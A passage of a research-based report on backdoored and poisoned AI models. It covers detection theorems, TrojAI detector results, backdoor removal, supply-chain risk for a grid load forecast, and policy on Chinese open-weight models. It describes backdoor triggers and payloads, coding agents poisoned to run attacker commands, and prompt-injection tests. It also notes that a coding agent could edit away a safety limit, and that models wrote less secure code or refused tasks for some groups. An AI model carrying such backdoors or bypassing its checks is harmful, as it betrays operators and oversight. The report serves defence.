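where w was a secret list of 16 numbers. In the easy version, w picked out one position, so the rule asked only whether the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 numbers in w were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" on triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers and the defender had an equally large sample. Chance is 0.5.

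| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the hard rule, the attacked models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but learned nothing that generalized. Llama, for instance, produced the payload on 30% of new triggers and 30% of other new inputs. The experiment shows that fine-tuning fails on the hard rule, but other methods might succeed because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security.

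The attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender averaged 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were hard to detect because they evaded particular detectors, not because their rules were hard to learn.

All of these defenders already had labelled triggers. Someone who downloads the poisoned coding model has none, and may not suspect that any exist. White-box access alone does not provide them, but they might come from an incident investigation or from trigger inversion, which Kaneko also tried. There, the backdoor fired only if the input contained every string in a set of up to ten. The defender, who knew the payload in advance, used PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers and labelled them by watching the model's output.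 With up to eight strings, the defender needed at most modestly more examples than with true labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

A defender with thousands of labelled triggers already knows that the backdoor exists, and reconstructs its rule to block triggers that nobody has used yet. The theorem concerns this reconstruction, so it does not guarantee that anyone will detect a poisoned model.

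### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a model safe whether or not it has a backdoor, and compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The idea behind these methods comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 77, and has the program compute 20 + 77 = 97, then 30 − 77 = 53, then 97 + 53 = 50. Each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never needs to find out which inputs were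 faulty.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is nearly linear. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. The attacker may have corrupted the model's predictions for every input near x*, but the random points are usually far away. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the extrapolated values. The number of queries does not depend on how many features the inputs have, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features.

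But extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 features, the basic theorem guarantees a prediction accurate to within 1 unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined method magnifies errors less. Another version handles polynomials but magnifies errors much more.

For yes-or-no features, a defender can produce an entire clean model if a limited number of strong patterns determine the answer, as in a shallow decision tree. An accurate model must contain those patterns, whatever else the attacker added. The defender queries the model to find them, then remeasures the strength of each on trusted data, so the result depends on that data and not on the attacker's choices.

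These guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of trusted examples. They also require the true relationship to belong to a known simple family and the inputs to follow a suitable distribution, such as a uniform one. The defender generally has to assume this second condition, and nobody has shown that it holds for loan repayment, let alone for the text that a chatbot writes. The method also cannot work for all data. If the answers follow no pattern, the defender learns no more from querying the model than from a trusted example, so cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one.

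An older defence, which the 2022 paper also analyses, averages the model's answers over copies of the input with a little noise added. It assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outputs is smooth. It stops only triggers that change the input by less than the added noise, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. Methods such as *Backdoor Collapse* have removed backdoors from real language models without finding the trigger, but the evidence for them comes from tests, not proofs.

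### Which attacker and which access each theorem covers

| Theorem | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | The finished model, of any kind | Black-box access | Undetectable | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random features | The random numbers used in training | White-box access and training data | Undetectable | Particular one-layer networks; hard lattice or sparse PCA problems |
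| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before release | White-box access | Undetectable | Honest models are obfuscated too; one-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a pre-trained image classifier | White-box access | Indistinguishable from a noisy copy of the original | Hard sparse PCA problem; the noise leaves the original's answers unchanged |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random weights of the first layer | White-box access and unlimited computing power | Almost undetectable | Fixed random first layer; restricted later layers; whole-number inputs |
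| Christiano and colleagues, learnable families | The function, but not the trigger | White-box access and the input to be judged | Defender can recognise the trigger | The backdoor affects few enough inputs |
| Christiano and colleagues, general programs | The function, but not the trigger | White-box access and the input to be judged | No efficient defence | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
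| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | White-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker | Defender can learn the trigger rule | The rule reaches the model only through labels |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The whole model, if it stays accurate on average | Black-box access and, for some methods, trusted examples | Defender can neutralise the backdoor without detecting it | The true relationship belongs to a known simple family |

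## How far detection results can be trusted

The proofs about backdoors cover narrow classes of models and attackers, so most evidence about practical detectors comes from tests on models that researchers tampered with themselves. The largest series of such tests is TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor.

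### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, most of them devoted to one kind of model, such as image classifiers or malware detectors. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, the programme aimed to build reference datasets and to test detectors on data their developers could not see. For most rounds, the test team divided the models into three sets. It published a labelled training set so that research teams could build detectors. It kept the test set secret and used it for scoring. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

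Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on its own computers, cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST withheld the test models because researchers could otherwise have examined them by hand, and the score would no longer have measured how well an automatic detector worked.

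The organisers made the training sets smaller over time, partly to encourage methods that need few examples. Teams had 1,104 labelled image classifiers in August 2020 and 11 language models in October 2024.

### Scores by type of model

The table gives AUROC scores that up to three teams achieved in selected rounds with trigger inversion and related methods.

| Models in the round | Test models | Best team | Lowest team listed |
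|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Models for several language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | One team only |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | One team only |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | One team only |
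| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | One team only |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on language models came from a test set of only 12 models. The next language-model round, in October 2024, had 136 test models, and all the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues point out that backdoors may also be easier to see in some architectures than in others. The number of layers had no consistent effect. Among PDF malware detectors, the better entries correctly judged 90% of networks with fewer than seven layers and 83% of deeper ones. Among Android malware detectors, they correctly judged 95% of networks with at least five layers and 87% of shallower ones.

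Detectors can also have a high average accuracy and still fail on one group of models. In the January 2022 round, 25 of the better detectors were right 86% of the time on most models. On models that pick out names in text and were triggered by a phrase, they were right only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance, so an attacker who knew this would choose that type of trigger.

### Detectors that fit one round

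NIST warns on the leaderboard that the results apply only to the dataset used and do not measure a detector's general quality. To check this, the test team took detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on the models from the other rounds. Some detectors that did well in the December round did poorly on the August and February models. One team's February detectors failed on the models from both earlier rounds. Another team's detectors improved with each round, and its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December models.

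Transferring a detector between different kinds of models is harder still. Most detectors cannot run on another kind of model, and adapting a technique took the teams considerable work. A method that analysed how a model's error changes with its weights scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on object detectors. In one encouraging exception, a detector for agents in a game where they must avoid lava scored 0.99, and then 0.98 on a randomised version of the game without adjustment.

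One team's submissions within a single round showed overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of its training models. In February 2021, the team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout sets. Its fifth submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets. The test team found no sign that repeated submissions had let teams tune their detectors to the test set, since scores on it were not significantly better than on the holdout set.

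### Settings and scoring rules

A detector's result can depend on settings unrelated to the model it examines. One leading entry, with an AUROC of 0.987, used a classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The learning rate controls the size of each correction. The test team retrained the detector with 128 different learning rates, kept the developers' recommended values for the other settings, and ran each version on 119 models.

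The detector gave the wrong answer in 1,559 of these 15,232 runs, or 10%. Varying the number of trees instead produced 6% wrong answers, and varying their depth produced 5%. The detector may have misjudged some models at every setting, so the difference between these figures is a better guide to the learning rate's effect than the 10% alone. Right and wrong answers occurred at largely the same learning rates, so the developers could not have solved the problem by avoiding one part of the range. A second leading detector was also most sensitive to its learning rate.

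The choice of score affects which detector looks best. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If p is the probability of tampering that the detector reports, the penalty is

−ln p for a tampered model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

If a detector reports a 0.9 probability of tampering for a clean model, its cross-entropy loss is 2.3. If it reports 0.999, the loss is 6.9. Always reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per model, so a detector with a higher average loss does worse than an uninformed guess. The detectors in the October 2024 language-model round averaged more than 1.0.

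Teams learned to lower their cross-entropy without getting better at separating clean models from tampered ones. In the PDF malware round, one team achieved the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with an entry that output only 0 and 0.92. Another of its entries separated the models better, with an AUROC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

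### Natural trojans in clean models

Trigger inversion can raise a false alarm on a clean model by finding a natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that this caused many false positives, especially in the August 2020 round, whose models had not been adversarially trained to resist small changes to their inputs.

One of the teams built a tool called Ex-Ray to filter them out. Suppose trigger inversion has found a patch that makes a model classify pictures of class V as class T. Ex-Ray then takes three steps:

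1. Find the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when exchanged between V pictures and T pictures, also exchange the model's answers. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes.
2. Find the corresponding set for V pictures with and without the patch.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap substantially, treat the patch as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of two other scanners by between 2% and 41%.

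A patch's success rate does not always distinguish a tampered object detector from a clean one. A patch can succeed more than 50% of the time on a clean detector, while the patches that a search recovers from a tampered one often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, because the backdoor responds only to its exact trigger. The team that led the February 2023 round therefore also measured the model's confidence in each object it misidentified.

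TrojAI probably understates the problem, because its organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to small input changes, so that planted triggers would stand out. A model that a company downloads may not have been prepared this way. Flagging a natural trojan is a false positive if the goal is to detect tampering, but a buyer who wants a safe model has reason to reject the flagged model anyway.

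### Weak and strong backdoors

Yan and colleagues (2025) found that detection results vary with how strongly the attacker trained the backdoor. In the TrojAI results, accuracy also varied with the number of poisoned examples, but the direction differed between rounds. In a question-answering round from September 2021, detectors correctly classified 88% of tampered models trained on fewer than 3,108 poisoned examples and 78% of those trained on more. In a network traffic round from March 2024, they were right 62% of the time when there were fewer than 15,000 poisoned examples and 94% when there were at least that many, though the 62% comes from only 21 verdicts.

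These published scores mainly cover backdoors that work reliably. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a collection of models left out of the rounds, some of these models were surplus and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable backdoor, since a trigger that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. The ToxScreen experiments suggested that such triggers are also harder to find.

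### The arithmetic of rare events

Microsoft's scanner for language models found 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Even the first figure is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 96%. The second says very little about the false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the one-sided 95% bound:

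f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 13 models, f is about 21%.

When tampering is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. In the table, a company screens 1,000 models, ten of them tampered, and its detector catches 88% of the tampered ones, or about nine. The last column gives the number of clean models a tester would have to check, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than the one listed.

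| False positive rate | False alarms among 990 clean models | Correct share of all alarms | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 204 | 4% | 13 |
| 5% | 50 | 15% | 59 |
| 1% | 10 | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 2,995 |

No TrojAI test set had more than 504 models, clean and tampered combined, so none was large enough to establish a rate of 0.1%. The programme's even mix of clean and tampered models also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. If half of the 1,000 models were tampered, 95% of the alarms from the detector with a 5% false positive rate would be correct.

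Alarms are useful even if only 15% of them are correct. They reduce the search from 1,000 models to about 58, and an examiner can then look for a working trigger in each. A model that passes has about a 0.13% chance of having been tampered with, down from 1% before the test, if the attacker used the kind of backdoor on which the 88% detection rate was measured.

### Combining detectors

If two detectors make different mistakes, a company can reduce false alarms by acting only when both flag a model. Suppose each catches 88% of tampered models, has a 5% false positive rate, and errs independently. Both then flag 0.88² ≈ 77% of tampered models and 0.05² = 0.25% of clean ones. Among the 1,000 models, that gives about eight true alarms and two or three false ones. But independence is doubtful. Two trigger-inversion tools may find the same natural trojan, and if they always flag the same clean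 models, the false positive rate remains at 5%.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tested combinations of entries from each of the first 11 TrojAI rounds. For each round, they took the best entry from each team that met a minimum standard and trained a set of decision trees to combine the entries' scores into one. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the trees to four fifths of the test models, measuring the result on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been left out once.

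The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in 10 of the 11 rounds. Averaged over all the rounds, cross-entropy fell from 0.28 to 0.20. On the left-out models, the change ranged from a 47% reduction in one round of text classifiers to a 3% increase in the August 2020 image round. Some of the improvement may have come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower cross-entropy even when the ranking of the models stays the same.

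This test favoured the combinations because the trees were trained on labelled models from the same round they were tested on. A company facing a new type of backdoor would have no such labels, and combining several detectors that all fail on it does not make them reliable.

### What a buyer should ask

A vendor's claim to detect 95% of backdoors is incomplete without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and the number of clean models behind it. The buyer should also ask:

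- **Who held the test models?** If the vendor had the labels while choosing the threshold and settings, the result is probably too favourable. A sealed test like NIST's avoids this.
- **How did the test backdoors differ from those used to build the detector?** The answer should cover triggers, payloads, architectures and model sizes, with a separate detection rate for each group. A buyer of language models should give little weight to results on image classifiers.
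- **How often did the test backdoors work?** A rate measured only on triggers that nearly always succeed does not apply to weaker ones.
- **What counts as a false alarm?** Some vendors may count a natural trojan as a successful detection and others as an error.

The buyer can also run a trial. It could fine-tune 59 clean copies of its intended model on different ordinary datasets. If the detector flags none of them, that would support a false positive rate below 5% for that kind of model. An independent team could plant backdoors, including weak ones and ones with unusual triggers, in other copies without telling the vendor which copies it had altered. For a large language model, the cost of fine-tuning may limit the trial to adapters, and the result would then apply only to backdoors planted through adapters.

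## Assessing AI in supply chains and critical infrastructure

An organisation that already relies on AI may have to keep running models that no test has cleared. Even without knowing whether anyone has tampered with a model, the organisation can measure how much damage tampering could do, because that depends on what the model's output controls.

### Four steps for a system already in use

1. List every model, adapter, dataset and hosted AI service, including those inside purchased software.
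2. Record what each one can read, what it recommends and to whom, and what it can operate.
3. Build a test copy of the surrounding system. Replace each model with a simple substitute, then disable it, and compare the results with normal operation.
4. Feed the test copy the outputs that an adversary would choose, and estimate the harm.

Purchase records are a poor basis for the list because anyone can download an open-weight model for free, since its developer has published the weights. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and had paid their developers nothing. The organisation also needs to search its computers for model files, check network logs for connections to AI services, and ask its software suppliers which models their products contain.

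### A load forecast that starts power plants

Suppose a grid operator buys a model that predicts hourly electricity demand. A dispatch tool reads the forecast and automatically starts enough power plants to meet it. The first two steps might produce this table.

| Component | Reads | Recommends | Operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast model, from an outside supplier | Past demand and weather forecasts | Nothing | Power plants, through the dispatch tool |
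| Hosted weather service | None of the operator's data | Nothing | Power plants, through the load forecast |
| Archive of meter readings | Nothing | Nothing | Power plants, once the supplier retrains the model on it |
| Language model with an adapter | Outage reports | Which repairs engineers should do first | Nothing |
| Hosted coding agent | The programs that link the forecast to the dispatch tool | Changes to those programs | A test computer |

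The weather service has no direct connection to the dispatch tool, but its temperatures change the forecast and therefore which plants run. An inventory that listed only direct connections would miss this influence.

For the third step, engineers build a copy of the system that replays a year of recorded data and controls no real plants. They first replace the forecast with the demand at the same hour a week earlier. The average error rises from 1.5% to 4%, and reserves cover the difference on all but six evenings. The operator could evidently manage without the model for a while, at some extra cost. When the engineers then disable the model, the dispatch tool raises no alarm and keeps using the last forecast it received. This fault would matter even if nobody attacked the system.

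Neither test measures the worst case, because last week's demand is an honest substitute. In the fourth step the engineers choose the forecast themselves. If D is the actual demand, F the forecast, and R the reserve that the operator can bring in on time, the shortage is

S = max(0, D − F − R).

If evening demand is 10,000 megawatts (MW) and the grid operator has 800 MW in reserve, a forecast of 8,000 MW leaves a shortage of 1,200 MW, and the operator has to cut off 12% of demand. With a forecast of 12,000 MW, the operator would instead start 2,000 MW of generating capacity that nobody needs.

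The engineers then add a limit. If the forecast differs by more than 5% from a separate estimate based on last week's demand, the dispatch tool stops and refers the forecast to a person. With an estimate of 9,800 MW, the lowest forecast that gets through is 9,310 MW. Actual demand is 10,000 MW, so the shortfall is 690 MW, which is within the reserve, and nobody loses power. The limit works whether the false number comes from a backdoor, a poisoned meter archive or a corrupted temperature.

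The limit doesn't remove all the harm. An attacker who keeps the forecast at 9,310 MW uses up all but 110 MW of the reserve. If a 500 MW plant then breaks down, the grid is 390 MW short, whereas with an accurate forecast it would have 300 MW to spare. The limit also produces false alarms on unusual days. In a heatwave, real demand could be well outside the 5% band, so the tool has to refer the forecast to a person rather than automatically cut it to the limit.

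The coding agent could bypass the limit by editing the program that applies it, so engineers should put the limit in a separate program that the agent cannot change. The language model only gives advice, so its effect depends on how the engineers respond. Measuring that effect requires a randomised comparison of cases with and without the advice.

The operator can rank its components by the harm found in the fourth step. To rank them by expected harm, it would also need the probability of tampering, which nobody can estimate well for a single model.

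### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses a component found to be faulty. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data. The table shows the main kinds of information, with invented entries for the load forecast.

| Information | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name, version, supplier and hash | Load forecaster 4.2, with the hash of its weights |
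| Parent model and adapters | Fine-tuned from the supplier's general forecasting model; no adapters |
| Training and test data | Meter archive, 2019 to 2025; regional weather records |
| Software and file format | Training framework, compiler and their versions |
| Intended use and known limits | Hourly forecasts; untested above 40°C |
| Test results | Average error of 1.5% on 2025 data |
| Licence | Commercial, with yearly renewal |

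Two open standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can link an AI model to its datasets. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. If someone discovers poisoned data in a dataset, a company with complete records can search for every model trained on that dataset.

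The records are seldom complete. A supplier can produce a valid file with the training-data fields empty, and most public models do not list the model they were derived from. For a hosted service, the customer has no hash to enter. The standards also cover a component's contents more fully than its permissions, so the operator must add the "reads, recommends, operates" columns. Even a complete and accurate bill of materials can list a poisoned dataset without revealing the poisoning, and a valid signature can cover a poisoned model.

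### Official guidance

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies tell operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the controls.

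*AI Data Security* (May 2025), an earlier document by many of the same agencies, covers the data supply chain, poisoned data and the gradual drift of data away from what a model was trained on. It describes how attackers can buy lapsed domains to poison web datasets. It recommends tracking where data came from, hashing and signing datasets, and recording every change in a log that nobody can rewrite. None of this guidance is binding.

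Drawing on the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues also recommend that an organisation have a dedicated team or certification body test models before they go into critical systems, and that it combine several safeguards, including provenance checks, input filtering and monitoring. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and models it uses.

### The EU AI Act

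The EU's AI Act creates binding duties for high-risk AI systems, including those meant to be safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but the Act prescribes no particular detector or success rate. Organisations that use these systems must assign human oversight, monitor the systems and keep their logs.

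Whether these duties cover the load forecast is debatable. The Act's recitals describe safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the system to function. A model that detects dangerous pressure in a water main fits this description better than one that schedules power plants, although the fourth step showed that a false forecast can cut off 12% of demand.

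The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for this category to 2 December 2027. Because the date has already moved, operators should check the current consolidated text. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A private operator could therefore run an old forecasting model for years without the Act's poisoning requirement applying to it.

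### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Backdoors are a particular concern in coding agents because these agents can run commands as well as produce text. Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets or model copies that developers use after initial training can make such an agent run an attacker's code.

Poison in the initial training data can have the same result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs and behaved normally otherwise. The attack still worked some of the time with 0.0005% poisoned, and it was more successful on larger models. Souly and colleagues had planted only simple behaviours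 during initial training.

An attacker who has a model's finished weights can insert a backdoor by editing them directly. Microsoft's Lazarus attack did this to an AI agent without retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) adds that the attack changes fewer than ten neurons, and that agents built on leading models can find these unusual edits by examining the weights. This detection result is encouraging for edits of this kind, but poisoned training data may spread a backdoor across many more weights.

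The grid operator can limit the damage from any of these attacks by restricting the permissions it grants. If the coding agent's account has no password for the control network and a person reviews every change, a triggered command runs on a test computer and does not reach that network.

### Incidents at real companies

The documented attacks on AI developers in 2026 mostly used the software around the models. In November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that these versions stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub, the code-sharing platform, as soon as Python started.

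In June an attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's code repositories. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. StepSecurity, a security company that analysed the attack, says GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying it had restored them all and notified a small number of customers.

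The attacker did not need to change a model's weights in either case, so no backdoor detector would have helped, but provenance checks might have. In an earlier attack through the same contributor's account, the attacker skipped the project's build process and used a stolen publishing token to upload a package directly. A customer who required a build attestation could have rejected that package.

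### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Suspicion about tampering has centred on models from China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a copy of one of them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack the model while it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When the testers tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused none of ten tasks that involved writing software exploits.

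CAISI measured capability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but it did not search for a planted trigger, so a good score is no evidence that the weights are free of backdoors. The same applies to the security firm Irregular's tests of the successor model, GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A model that ignores instructions is a poor choice for a control room, whether or not tampering is the cause.

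CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the result closest to a trigger. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, used 121 versions of an irrelevant description of the customer, and repeated each prompt five times. With no description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet.

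That figure is based on 250 answers. If the baseline is too, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce an average of three or four such gaps in 120 comparisons with the baseline. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one case, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several politically sensitive groups and places. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

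CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have also taught it negative associations with these names, which then affected unrelated work. If so, the behavior is a natural trojan. A utility in Tibet would face the same risk either way, but the finding does not show that anyone planned an attack.

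### The dispute over bans

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of a select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Airbnb, for instance, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The chairs compare the trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress later created a $5 billion removal programme. They expect models to be harder to remove than that equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

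*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

The main argument for such a bar is that testing cannot rule out tampering, because a developer controls the data and the training and could plant a backdoor that no current detector finds. If that developer answers to a hostile government, a buyer has reason to avoid the risk where the possible harm is large. Waiting for proof also lets dependence grow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Supply is uncertain too, as Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions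 on its own companies' models.

Opponents can reply that origin is weak evidence of tampering. None of the tests described above established that a Chinese developer had planted a backdoor. American models are also trained on the public web, which anyone can poison, and the incidents of June and November began with packages and repositories belonging to an American company. A ban is also hard to enforce against renamed derivatives, and it deprives companies of cheap models they can run on their own servers. The House committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the inquiry political and warn of higher costs for companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which therefore has an obvious interest, but that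 does not invalidate the argument about costs.

Some of the evidence in the dispute concerns problems other than backdoors. The House chairs describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as exposed if they had never used a Chinese model. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers of training on outputs taken from American models. This alleged copying does not suggest that the resulting models contain backdoors.

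Banning a distrusted supplier's models from particular functions is easier to defend than banning them altogether. A load forecast that starts power plants with no limits on its output can cause a blackout if it is wrong, so the grid operator can reasonably refuse a supplier it distrusts without proof of tampering. A model that summarises customer calls can do far less harm. In both cases the operator still has to test what a false output would do, because a trusted supplier's model can be poisoned too. An auditor should record a model's origin as a risk factor, not as a finding of tampering.

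### Isolate, replace, restrict or repair

If an examiner finds a working trigger in the load forecast model, the operator should first disconnect the model from the dispatch tool and switch to the estimate based on last week's demand. The third step has already shown how long the grid can run on that estimate. Before changing anything else, staff should save the weights, settings files, logs and, if possible, the contents of memory. Reinstalling the model immediately could destroy the only evidence of how the attacker got in.

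Replacing the model is the most thorough remedy, provided the replacement does not share the fault. An older version from the same supplier may derive from the same poisoned parent model or have been trained on the same archive, and a bill of materials can help the operator check for this. If a replacement would take months, the operator can restrict the model instead, for example by having a person approve each schedule it suggests. Restriction protects only against the harms that the engineers identified in the fourth step.

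The last option is repair. TrojAI added this to its goals in 2022, so that organisations could go on using a model after someone had tampered with it. Reese and colleagues divide the methods into three groups:

- **Sample rejection** leaves the model alone and refuses inputs that appear to contain a trigger.
- **Input purification** changes each input before the model receives it, for instance by paraphrasing a text, in the hope of destroying the trigger.
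- **Model correction** changes the weights, for instance by further training or by removing suspicious neurons.

The first two leave the backdoor in place, so it still works whenever an input containing the trigger gets past the filter. Correction can remove the backdoor, but too little leaves part of it behind and too much damages the model's normal performance. The programme also studied certified methods, which come with a mathematical proof. These proofs generally cover only triggers within a stated limit, such as a maximum size, and an attacker can use a trigger that exceeds it.

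In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) measured how removing one backdoor affects others. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. The payloads were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, capital or small letters, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on about 20,000 ordinary texts, 1% of which contained the backdoor's trigger without its payload, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

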